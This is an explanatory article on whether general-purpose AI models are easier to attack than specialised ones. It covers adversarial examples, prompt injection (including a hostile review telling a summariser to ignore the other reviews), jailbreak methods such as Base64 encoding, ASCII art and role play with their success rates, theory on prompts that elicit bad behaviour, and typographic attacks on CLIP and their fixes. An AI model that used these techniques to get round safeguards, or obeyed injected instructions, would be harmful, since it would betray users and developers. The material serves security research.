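# Are general-purpose models easier to attack than models trained for one task?

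## What is being compared, and what counts as an attack surface?

A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model in the technical literature, is a machine-learning model trained on broad data and meant for many tasks. The best-known kind are the large language models behind chatbots, and others handle images, tables and time series. A specialised model does one task, and its developer either trains it from scratch for that task or trains an existing model further. Someone who needs a single job done can often use either kind. The choice affects security as well as cost and quality, since the two may differ in how easily an outsider can make them misbehave.

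Suppose an online shop wants a one-paragraph summary of the customer reviews for each product. The quick way is to write an instruction, paste the reviews below it and send the text to a general-purpose language model. The slower way is to gather sets of reviews, each with a good summary, and train a model to turn reviews into summaries. This model needs no instruction because it only summarises reviews.

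*Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, 2023) describes the difference in terms of a prompt P and data D. The developer writes P, which stays fixed. D is the reviews, which any customer can add to. The general-purpose model receives P and D together as one text, while the specialised model receives only D. Piet and colleagues built both versions, for this job and six others, to see which an attacker could hijack more easily.

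### Four set-ups that are easy to confuse

"Trained for one task" can mean several things, and they differ in ways that matter for security.

Zero-shot use means applying a general-purpose model to a task without changing its weights, the numbers learned in training. The prompted review summariser is an example, but zero-shot use need not involve written instructions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, 2025) studied forecasting models that take in a series of past values and return future ones, with their weights frozen.

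A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns only from data for its own task. This approach is common for tabular data and forecasting but rare for tasks like summarizing a shop's reviews, because learning to write fluently takes far more text than those reviews contain.

A fine-tuned base model falls in between. A base model is a language model trained only to continue text, so given a page of reviews, it may well produce another review. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, can teach it to produce a summary instead. The resulting model draws on broad training but has not been trained to follow requests.

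Some developers fine-tune a model that has already been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to carry out requests written in its input. Piet and colleagues expected such a model to remain open to hijacking because it could already interpret many tasks, but they did not test this. They also complained that providers tended to offer only instruction-tuned models, so a developer who sets out to build a specialised model may end up fine-tuning one of these by default.

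A finding about one of these set-ups may not hold for the others. For example, if a model trained from scratch ignores a hostile instruction, that is only weak evidence that a chatbot model with some extra training on reviews would ignore it too. The distinction between base and instruction-tuned models mostly doesn't apply to image classifiers and forecasting models, so the useful comparison there is between zero-shot use, fine-tuning and training from scratch.

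### From software to models

The idea of an attack surface comes from software security. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) defines it using three sets of resources. M contains the entry and exit points, the pieces of code that take data in from outside or send it out. C contains the channels, such as network sockets, through which an attacker connects. I contains the untrusted data items, meaning files, cookies, database records and other stored material that both the system and the attacker can reach.

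Simply counting these resources would mislead, because a routine that runs with full administrator rights is worth more to an attacker than one with few rights. Manadhata and colleagues therefore give each resource a damage potential-effort ratio, written *der*. It compares the harm an attacker could do by using the resource with the work needed to get access to it. The attack surface is then a triple of sums:

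⟨ Σ der(m) for m in M,  Σ der(c) for c in C,  Σ der(d) for d in I ⟩

A larger measurement means that an attacker can probably exploit whatever flaws the code has with less effort and to worse effect, not that the code has more flaws. The measure is useful only for comparing systems that do similar work, such as the two mail servers on which Manadhata and colleagues tried it. Even then, a smaller surface is not always safer. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) points out that uninstalling security software also reduces the attack surface.

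By this measure, the two review summarisers would score about the same. Both read text from the same database over the same connection, and both can run with the same rights on the shop's servers. They differ in what a hostile review can make them do. The specialised model has learned to produce summaries, whereas the general-purpose model can also translate, write code or draft an advertisement for a rival product.

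For models, then, the definition of an attack surface has to include behaviour. Here it means all the ways an attacker can give a system input, and the behaviour and resources the attacker can reach through them. The inputs might be typed prompts, uploaded images, web pages or search results. The resources might be private documents, an email account or the power to run commands. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also includes training data, because developers of general-purpose models collect it from many places on the internet, which gives attackers many chances to plant harmful data. An engineer can look up the privileges of a routine on a Unix machine, but there is no such list of the texts a language model might produce, so the 2007 calculations are harder to apply to models.

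Whether general-purpose deployment enlarges the attack surface therefore depends on how many ways in there are, how easily an attack through each one succeeds, and how much harm follows when it does. A system can do badly on one of these measures and well on another. A general-purpose summariser with no tools may be easy to hijack and still do nothing worse than print a false summary. A model that reads and sends a company's email could be much harder to hijack and still be the bigger risk.

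### Three kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. In a famous case from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a network labels a picture of a panda correctly, then labels it "gibbon" after an unnoticeable change. The change shifted the pixels by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

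Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect using a linear model, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight of average size m and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every input by a tiny amount ε in the harmful direction shifts the total by εmn, which is a large change when the input has thousands of pixels. The argument doesn't depend on the model being general-purpose. One of their test models only told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when pixels were shifted by a quarter of the range from black to white, a far larger alteration than the panda's, but one that left the digits easy for people to read.

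Prompt injection instead uses the meaning of text, with the attacker hiding instructions in data that a language model processes to divert it from its task. In the shop's case, a competitor could post a review telling the model to ignore the other reviews and report that every customer hated the product. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel.

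A jailbreak is a user prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent. NIST gives the example of a chatbot that refuses a request containing a forbidden word but answers when the user draws the word in ASCII art, a picture made of keyboard characters.

These last two attacks involve different parties. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak as an attack by the user against the model's designer, and a prompt injection as an attack by an outsider against the user. Piet and colleagues use the terms differently, counting a jailbreak as prompt injection when the rules it breaks are part of the prompt.

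Adversarial examples threaten all four set-ups. Prompt injection works only on a model that will act on requests in its input, and jailbreaks apply only to a model with safety training. A specialised model may therefore be trivially immune to jailbreaks because it has no refusals to bypass.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, which sometimes include the model's confidence in each answer. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. When a company fine-tunes a public model and keeps the new version private, attacks on that version are often grey-box, because the attacker can download and study the original.

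Black-box attackers can also build an attack against a substitute model they do have, then try it on the target. This often works for adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the same altered image can fool models with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data.

The standard white-box attack on image models is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed it as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. PGD calculates the gradient, which shows how to change the input to raise the model's error fastest, and takes a small step in that direction. If the altered input is now further from the original than the threat model allows, PGD moves it back to the limit. It then repeats these steps.

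### Measuring success

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still answers correctly under a stated attack. Let f be the model, S the set of changes the attacker may make, and xᵢ and yᵢ the test inputs and their correct answers, with n inputs in all. In the worst case,

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min over δ in S of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. An input counts only if no permitted change δ produces a wrong answer. Since no experiment can try every change, a published figure is usually an upper limit, and a better attack could lower it. The attacker's knowledge matters too. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under black-box attacks.

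For language models, researchers more often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the stated result:

attack success rate = (1/m) Σⱼ J(rⱼ)

Here m is the number of attempts, rⱼ is the model's response to attempt j, and J is a human or automatic judge that gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that many published attack success rates are the share of the attacker's goals that were met, with a goal counted as met if any one of many attempts succeeds. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, since 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. An older study of jailbreaks on Meta's Llama 2 used that number of tries. It reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it picked the best of 392 responses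 for its own method and allowed the rival only one.

The judge can distort the result as well. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes and FPR is the share of failures that it labels as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Such a gap is a concern when one model writes long conversational replies and the other prints a single line.

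### What can spoil a comparison

An ideal experiment would compare two models that differ only in how broad they are, but a general-purpose model and a specialised one usually differ in many other ways.

General-purpose and specialised models differ most obviously in size and architecture. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images, so a large general-purpose model might resist attacks better than a small specialised one simply because it is larger. Training data and methods matter at least as much. When Goodfellow and colleagues added adversarial examples to a network's training, its error rate on them fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. If only the specialised model in a comparison has been trained this way, its advantage may have little to do with specialisation.

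Differences in clean accuracy, meaning accuracy without any attack, make it harder to compare the damage attacks do. Suppose an attack doubles one forecaster's error from 0.1 to 0.2 and raises another's from 0.4 to 0.6. The first forecaster's error grows more in relative terms, but it is still much more accurate than the second. Zhang and colleagues use a relative measure to compare models with different starting errors, but warn that it can exaggerate the damage when the starting error is very low, so they also plot absolute errors. Any comparison of a general-purpose model with a more accurate specialist needs both measures.

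Attack success rates also depend on the attacker's effort. Nasr and colleagues studied 12 published defences for language models, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They designed attacks using knowledge of each defence, known as adaptive attacks, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. A low rate may therefore show only that nobody tried very hard, and two models' rates are comparable only if the attackers worked about equally hard on both.

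Gradient masking can make a vulnerable model look robust, even to a careful tester. A model's gradients are masked when they give no useful guidance for finding the adversarial examples that exist, so PGD fails. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They defeated six of these completely and one partly, and reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the defences.

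Numerical instability or a very long chain of calculations can cause masking by accident. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs. One is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and more. Another is random guessing that finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, which makes comparisons even harder. Two models can both have usable gradients, but if one model's are worse, a test that relies on PGD alone will make that model look more robust.

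## Why might breadth make a model easier to attack, and why might it not?

A general-purpose model accepts more kinds of input than a specialised one and can produce more kinds of output. An attacker could exploit both differences. But breadth comes from extensive, varied training, which could also make a model harder to fool.

### Inputs that safety training missed

A chatbot model gets most of its abilities from pretraining on a huge body of text. Safety training, on far fewer examples, then teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that safety training can't cover everything the model learned in pretraining. They called the problem mismatched generalization, meaning that the model's abilities extend to some inputs where its refusals fail.

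Their clearest example used Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. OpenAI's GPT-4, then new, had learned enough Base64 in pretraining to read requests written in it, but its safety training had probably included few or no such requests. GPT-4 answered 3% of a set of 32 harmful requests in plain English and 34% of them in Base64. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the Base64 versions because it couldn't read the encoding, not because it was better at refusing, and 91% of its replies were confused or off the point. A specialised model is limited in much the same way with most strange inputs.

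More capable models were not always at greater risk, though. A role-playing prompt from a public website worked on 97% of the requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% of those to GPT-4 and none of those to Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role play. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale can "shift the attack surface", and they expected the surface to grow as models gained abilities that attackers could combine. They also warned that a filter less capable than the model behind it will let through requests that the model can read but the filter cannot.

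Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly because the companies kept their training data private. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called their explanation a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for such failures were not well enough understood.

### More outputs to aim for

An attacker who controls the input to a spam filter can only try to get spam through or get a real message blocked. A chatbot can produce insults, false medical advice or malicious code, and its developer has to prevent all of them, while an attacker needs to elicit only one.

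The developer also can't list all the dangerous prompts and block them. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that no finite list is complete. Adding a harmless request, and an instruction to ignore it, before the longest prompt on the list produces a prompt that still works but isn't on the list, because it is longer than every prompt there.

This proof is a weaker argument against breadth than it looks. Real models have a maximum input length, so the set of dangerous prompts is finite, though enormous. Even if the set were infinite, the prompts in it could be very hard to find. The same construction also works on a narrow text model that ignores irrelevant padding.

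### Can a long enough prompt draw out anything?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a bad behaviour rare but doesn't remove it, some prompt will bring it back.

They give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and they write the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture:

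P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component and P₊ a well-behaved one. The number α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has entered a prompt, and a well-aligned model has a very small α. A prompt s changes the weights in the way that evidence changes a probability under Bayes' rule. The odds of the bad component against the good one become

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

A prompt made of sentences that P₋ often produces and P₊ rarely does will therefore raise the odds. Suppose each such sentence multiplies them by at least e^β on average, and that the bad component's expected score is never above some negative number γ. The theorem then guarantees a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε, for any small ε, with a length in sentences of

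(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, this comes to (20.7 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or about five sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences, because the length depends on the logarithm of α.

Assuming that the model is a mixture is a weak assumption, because any distribution can be split into two parts. The other conditions are stronger. The bad component has to stay bad after every possible prompt, and it has to remain distinguishable from the good one however much text has gone before. The theorem doesn't cover a model that produces one bad sentence in a thousand at random, regardless of what it has just read, because that model has no persistently bad component for a prompt to bring out. Its bad behaviour has a non-zero probability, but no prompt can make it more likely. The result is often shortened to the claim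 that a prompt can draw out anything with non-zero probability, which omits the requirement that the bad component be persistent.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody knows how to extract P₋ from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to show a bad trait, such as disagreeableness, and prompted the original with sentences the copy wrote. The original took on the trait after roughly three sentences, about as many as their estimates of α and β implied. An opening instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

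The experiment supports the mechanism, but only for two fairly mild traits. It is weaker evidence that real models are mixtures of this kind, because Wolf and colleagues got α and β by fitting a line to measurements of the same model. Their estimate of β was five times higher for the safety-trained model than for the version with only pretraining. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to elicit.

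The theorem doesn't compare broad models with narrow ones. Breadth is relevant to it mainly because broad training data contains more kinds of bad behaviour. *Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different statistical framework. It concludes that a model that has learned its training text well can reproduce the harmful behaviour in it, and that safety training never moves all the probability onto safe answers. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) extends this line of theory to whole systems that use filters with limited computing power to check prompts and outputs.

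A classifier that can output only "spam" or "not spam" has no abusive component to draw out, although an attacker can still make it output the wrong label. A base model fine-tuned to write summaries probably keeps traces of its pretraining, but experiments would have to test whether those traces behave like a persistent P₋.

### Robustness needs more data

One argument that breadth helps a model resist attacks is that resistance takes more training data than ordinary accuracy does, and general-purpose models have the most data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves the first part for a simple problem. Each example is a list of d numbers, which vary randomly around a centre θ for one class and around −θ for the other. The noise is low enough that a single labelled example is enough to train a classifier with an error rate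 of at most 1%. But if an attacker may change every number by up to ε, keeping the error that low can take on the order of ε²√d examples, and no learning method can do much better. For examples with 10,000 numbers each, √d is 100.

A classifier built from one example copies that example's noise into its weights. The noise mostly cancels out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make it add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model. In this problem, the noise in each number is about d^¼ times as large as the signal. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, so the attacker can shift the total by about ε × d × d^¼/√n. The signal adds up to about d, which is larger than the attacker's shift once n exceeds about ε²√d.

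Schmidt and colleagues found something similar with photographs. They trained a network on attacked CIFAR-10 images, and it learned to classify its whole training set correctly under attack. On new images, it scored 87% without an attack and 47% with one. The size of the gap depends on the data, though. In a second problem, where every number was +1 or −1, rounding the inputs undid small attacks, so the extra examples were no longer necessary.

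Broad pretraining might supply the missing data, but the theorem is about labelled examples of the task itself, which pretraining may not contain. The theorem also shows only that more data is necessary, so ordinary training might still leave a model vulnerable, however much data it uses.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies this problem in a simplified version of the network behind language models. The model trains on T classification tasks, then handles a new one using N labelled examples in its input, with its weights frozen. If pretraining includes attacks, the gap between the model's error under attack and the lowest error any classifier could achieve shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T + 1/N. Without attacks in pretraining, a gap remains even with unlimited tasks and examples, except on the simplest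 kind of data.

Kumano found the same pattern in small transformers that classified photographs from categories they hadn't trained on. On the Caltech-256 collection, the model with ordinary pretraining scored 78.0% on clean images and 23.8% under attack. With adversarial pretraining, the scores were 74.6% and 62.4%. Broad training can therefore carry robustness over to new tasks, but only if the model was trained for robustness. A large developer could do this training once and license the result. No one yet knows whether it would work at the scale of today's general-purpose models.

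### Shortcuts

A narrow model may also depend on shortcuts, meaning features that predict the answer in its training data but are easy to disturb. A model that only has to tell cows from camels might do well by detecting grass or sand.

Kumano's analysis shows how training can favour fragile features. In the simplest case, the best classifier gives feature i a weight of μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where μᵢ is the feature's average strength and λᵢ is its variance. The number τ is zero for ordinary training and grows with the size of the attack the classifier must resist. Suppose one feature has strength 1 and variance 1, and a second has strength 0.1 and variance 0.01. Ordinary training gives them weights of 1 and 10, so each adds 1 to the average score, for a total of 2. An attacker can cancel that total by shifting the second feature by 0.2. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.5 and about 0.1, and the same shift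 removes only 0.02 from an average score of 0.51.

Kumano's model keeps relying on faint features after ordinary training, no matter how many tasks it is trained on. But all of those tasks have the same pattern of strong and faint features. More varied training might still discourage such shortcuts, because a feature that works for one task would mislead the model on the next.

### Does learning several tasks help?

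In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Mao, Gupta and colleagues argued that image models are vulnerable partly because they learn too few tasks. In their networks, a shared backbone extracted features from an image, and a separate output network handled each task, such as estimating depth or outlining objects.

An attacker who wants to disturb all M tasks together has to follow the average of their gradients. If the gradients point in unrelated directions they partly cancel, and the model's vulnerability falls in proportion to 1/√M. When every pair of gradients has the same correlation ρ, the formula of Mao and colleagues becomes

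√((1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M)

With 25 unrelated tasks, the vulnerability is 0.2 times that of a single task. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.72 times, and adding more tasks cannot bring it below 0.71.

Often, though, an attacker needs to disturb only one task. Mao and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that misjudges the colour of a traffic light but sees everything else correctly. Their theorem doesn't cover attacks on a single task, so they tested such attacks on 110 models, each trained on a main task and one extra task. When the main task was attacked, 90 of the 110 did better than a model trained on that task alone, and the average improvement was about 10%.

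Later work made this look less general. In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with 935 combinations of tasks. The benefit held when they limited the total size of the change to an image, but became unreliable when they limited the change to each pixel and allowed somewhat stronger attacks. Among larger networks, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than their single-task counterparts. Choosing the extra tasks carefully still helped, and their vulnerability mattered more than their number.

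Sharing a backbone can also let an attack on one task damage the others. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, found that this damage grew as the tasks shared more of the network. None of these models performed more than about a dozen related vision tasks, so they are much narrower than a general-purpose model.

### Fifty ways in

A simple calculation shows how the arguments for and against breadth interact. Suppose an attacker has n independent routes into a system and each works with probability p. The chance that at least one works is

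1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a narrow model has one route of attack that works 1% of the time, an attacker has a 1% chance of success. If a broad model has fifty independent routes that each work 1% of the time, an attacker who tries them all has about a 39% chance. If the developer hardens every route until it works only 0.02% of the time, that chance falls back to about 1%. Hardening can therefore offset breadth, but while the chances are small, a model with fifty times as many routes needs each one to be fifty times less likely to work.

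Real routes are rarely independent. If fifty routes each work 1% of the time, the attacker's overall chance of success could be anywhere from 1%, if they all work or fail together, to 50%, if no two ever work on the same occasion. Shared causes lower that chance. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites evidence that a single direction in a language model's internal activations can control whether it refuses, so many jailbreaks may succeed or fail for the same reason.

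Requests also differ in difficulty. If one request in a hundred gets through by every route and the rest by none, each route has a 1% success rate, and trying all fifty routes succeeds no more often than trying one. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) models success rates as varying widely between requests, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that, because of this variation, an average rate should not be put into the formula.

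Figures from Wei and colleagues show this effect. On a larger set of 317 requests, their three best attacks worked on GPT-4 93%, 86% and 86% of the time. If the attacks were independent, at least one would have worked on 99.9% of the requests. At least one actually worked on 96%, so GPT-4 resisted all three far more often than the formula predicts.

Combining routes can have the opposite effect. Three of the simpler techniques worked on 0%, 16% and 38% of the original 32 requests to Claude v1.3. If their successes were independent, at least one would have worked on 48% of requests when tried separately, but a single prompt that used all three worked on 66%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) offers mismatched generalization as an explanation. A model may have learned to resist each technique alone without having seen anything like the combination in its safety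 training.

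## How do general and specialised models compare on manipulated images?

Researchers can compare general-purpose and specialised models unusually closely on images, because they have tested both kinds built on the same network designs. Most of these tests use CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, as the general-purpose model.

### Matching pictures with words

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web, each with accompanying text. One of CLIP's two networks turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. Training moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own text and further from those of other texts.

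To classify a photograph, a developer writes a phrase for each possible class, such as "a photo of a dog". If u is the embedding of the photograph and vₖ the embedding of the phrase for class k, the score for that class is

cos(u, vₖ) = u · vₖ / (|u| |vₖ|)

The score is highest when the two embeddings point in the same direction, and CLIP outputs the class with the highest score. Users can add a class just by writing a new phrase for it.

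A supervised classifier learns from images that people have sorted into a fixed list of classes, usually the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It can't output a class that isn't on the list. It learns a set of weights for each class from the labelled images and never processes the class names, so nothing in its training connects a picture of a dog with the letters d, o and g.

### Unusual photographs

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP in zero-shot use with classifiers trained on ImageNet. The models were compared in four pairs, each sharing a network design. Two pairs used ResNets, an older design, and two used vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them together. Matching the designs rules out design as an explanation for any difference between the models, but CLIP was still trained on far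 more data, and of a different kind.

Some of the tests involved no attacker and measured accuracy under natural distribution shift, where images are unmodified but differ from the training images. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the supervised ResNet50 scored 76.1% and CLIP 59.9%. On paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same kinds of object, the supervised model scored 35.1% and CLIP 60.5%. On sketches, the supervised model scored 22.2% and CLIP 35.5%.

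The advantage was smaller with transformers. In the most accurate matched pair, CLIP was far ahead on renditions and sketches, but the supervised model was slightly ahead on video frames and on a set of photographs known to fool classifiers. CLIP may also have benefited from training on similar images. When Wang and colleagues removed test images that resembled a public part of CLIP's training data, CLIP's accuracy fell on a newer version of ImageNet. They couldn't access the rest of the training data, so they couldn't tell how much of CLIP's lead came from this overlap.

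CLIP had no such lead on photographs that had been digitally blurred, darkened or covered in noise. Across 15 kinds of corruption, the best supervised transformer averaged 60.1% accuracy and its CLIP counterpart 43.9%, a gap about as wide as on clean photographs. Handling sketches well evidently doesn't make a model good at handling corrupted photographs, and neither result is strong evidence of how it would handle changes chosen by an attacker.

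### Small hostile changes

Wang and colleagues ran ten common adversarial attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of the range from black to white. Averaging their results over the ten attacks gives the following accuracies:

| Network design | Supervised, clean | CLIP, clean | Supervised, attacked | CLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 59.9% | 33.4% | 27.8% |
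| ResNet101 | 76.2% | 62.3% | 32.1% | 30.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7% | 63.4% | 48.6% | 33.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2% | 66.9% | 49.0% | 34.6% |

CLIP did worse in every pair, but it also started lower, and the attacks never widened the gap. Wang and colleagues allow for the different starting points with a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = a₂ − β(a₁)

Here a₁ is a model's clean accuracy, a₂ is its accuracy on the harder test, and β(a₁) is the accuracy on the harder test expected of a supervised model with the same clean accuracy. On this measure, CLIP and the supervised models did about equally well under the ten attacks. For ImageNet's own classes, a developer would still get more correct answers from the supervised model.

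The average combines very different results for different attackers. An attacker with full knowledge of the model could defeat either kind. Two attacks that repeatedly follow the gradient reduced every CLIP model to 0% accuracy and the supervised models to at most 2.1%.

CLIP lost much more accuracy than the supervised ViT-B/16 under black-box attacks that estimated the gradient from the model's confidence scores. One such attack cut the ViT-B/16's accuracy from 84.2% to 75.5%, a loss of about 9 points, and CLIP's from 66.9% to 42.8%, a loss of 24.

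Images altered to fool a substitute model, another ResNet, did more damage to the supervised ResNet101 than to its CLIP counterpart. The CLIP model kept about 55% accuracy and the supervised model between 44% and 52%, even though CLIP had started 14 points behind. This is probably because the supervised model was more similar to the substitute and shared more of its weaknesses. Both kinds of transformer lost about 5 points or less. This type of attack depends on having a good substitute. Popular general-purpose models are easy to obtain, so an attacker may have a good substitute for any specialised model built on one.

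Wang and colleagues repeated the attacks on CIFAR-10. The supervised ViT-B/16 kept 91% accuracy under white-box attacks that repeatedly follow the gradient, but 84% under black-box attacks and 0% under another white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack working better than a white-box one as a warning sign, so the 91% probably reflects a failed attack.

### Words in the picture

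An attacker can also fool CLIP without any calculation, by writing the name of another object on a piece of paper and leaving the paper in the scene. CLIP then labels a clock next to a note with the word "taxi" on it as a taxi. Researchers call this a typographic attack.

Wang and colleagues printed the name of a randomly chosen wrong class in several places on each test image. On ImageNet, the supervised ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 80.1%, and the model picked the printed class 0.02% of the time. CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 45.6%, and it picked the printed class 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues report that CLIP's average accuracy across ImageNet and CIFAR-10 was 34.74 percentage points below that of the supervised models.

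On CIFAR-10, the supervised ResNet50 scored only 13.9%, because the pictures are tiny and the printed words hide much of them. But it picked the printed class just 8% of the time, about as often as it would if its mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. The CLIP version picked the printed class 99.4% of the time. The words affected the supervised model only by covering the picture, whereas they determined nearly all of the CLIP version's answers.

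CLIP's ability to read is the clearest case of a general ability creating a weakness, because words added to an image can mislead the model. Images on the web often contain words that also appear in the accompanying text, so learning to read helps CLIP match the two. A classifier trained on ImageNet's numbered classes never learns to read, so it is immune to this attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo was similarly immune to harmful requests written in Base64 because it could not understand them.

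Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested the attack with real handwriting. Their benchmark, *SCAM*, has 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of object, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, and a second version of each photograph with the word covered up. They asked 99 vision-language models, mostly versions of CLIP and close relatives, to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. Accuracy was 26 points lower on average when the word was visible. One of OpenAI's original CLIP models fell from 99% to 34%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

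That two-way choice helps the attacker, because the word on the note is always one of the two possible answers. A warehouse system that chooses among 40 product names would be harder to mislead with the word "taxi", though an attacker who knew the list could write one of those names instead.

Model size made no noticeable difference in *SCAM*, but training data did. One network design scored 89% under attack after training on a large unfiltered collection of web images, but 71% after training on a version filtered with OpenAI's CLIP to keep the images that best matched their text. Such a filter probably favours pictures that contain the words of their own captions, which would give the new model CLIP's weakness to text in images.

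Westerhoff and colleagues also tested chat models that accept images, many of which connect an image network like CLIP's to a language model. LLaVA, an open model, lost 41 points in its 13-billion-parameter version and 14 in its 34-billion-parameter version, which uses the same image network. GPT-4o lost 3 points and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8. A 90-billion-parameter Llama model lost 28, so size alone does not guarantee resistance. The pattern suggests that a strong language model can often recognise that a note beside a clock is only a note. The greater breadth of the best chat models removed most of the problem that CLIP's breadth had created. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may do better.

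### Switching off the reading

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced the weakness to particular parts of CLIP. In a vision transformer, components called attention heads bring information from the patches of the image to an element called the class token, whose final state becomes the embedding. Hufe and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict either the object or the printed word from the class token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network.

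Hufe and colleagues then measured how much of each head's attention went to patches containing text. A few heads scored far above the rest, and the sharp rise came only after the layers that contained them. To check that these heads caused the mistakes, the researchers shifted the heads' attention away from the image patches, which weakened the attack, and toward them, which strengthened it.

Their repair ranks the heads by this score and switches them off one at a time, skipping any whose removal doesn't help. It stops before accuracy on clean images falls by a full percentage point. It switches off at most a tenth of the heads and leaves the weights unchanged. Accuracy under typographic attack rose by up to 22 points on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The largest drop in accuracy on an ordinary image collection was 1.7 points, on photographs of aircraft.

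Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) located the heads by a different method in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They broke down each head's output into simpler features and looked for heads whose features responded to images that had nothing in common except text. They also built an adaptive version that switches a head off only when its output is unusually strong for a picture without text. Liu and colleagues compared these repairs with Dyslexify and with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that adds a learned token before each class name. The figures are averages over five CLIP models:

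| Repair | Clean ImageNet-100 | Real photographs with misleading notes | ImageNet-100 with misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, always on | 81.1% | 70.8% | 76.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, adaptive | 81.2% | 69.4% | 76.2% |

The 2026 repair recovers most of the accuracy lost to misleading text on ImageNet-100, and lowers accuracy on clean images by less than half a point on average. Some drops were larger. A variant that chose the heads without labelled data lowered one large model's accuracy by 2.9 points, which the adaptive version reduced to 0.4. All the attacked images came from fixed collections, so the table doesn't show how well the repairs would work against attacks adapted to them.

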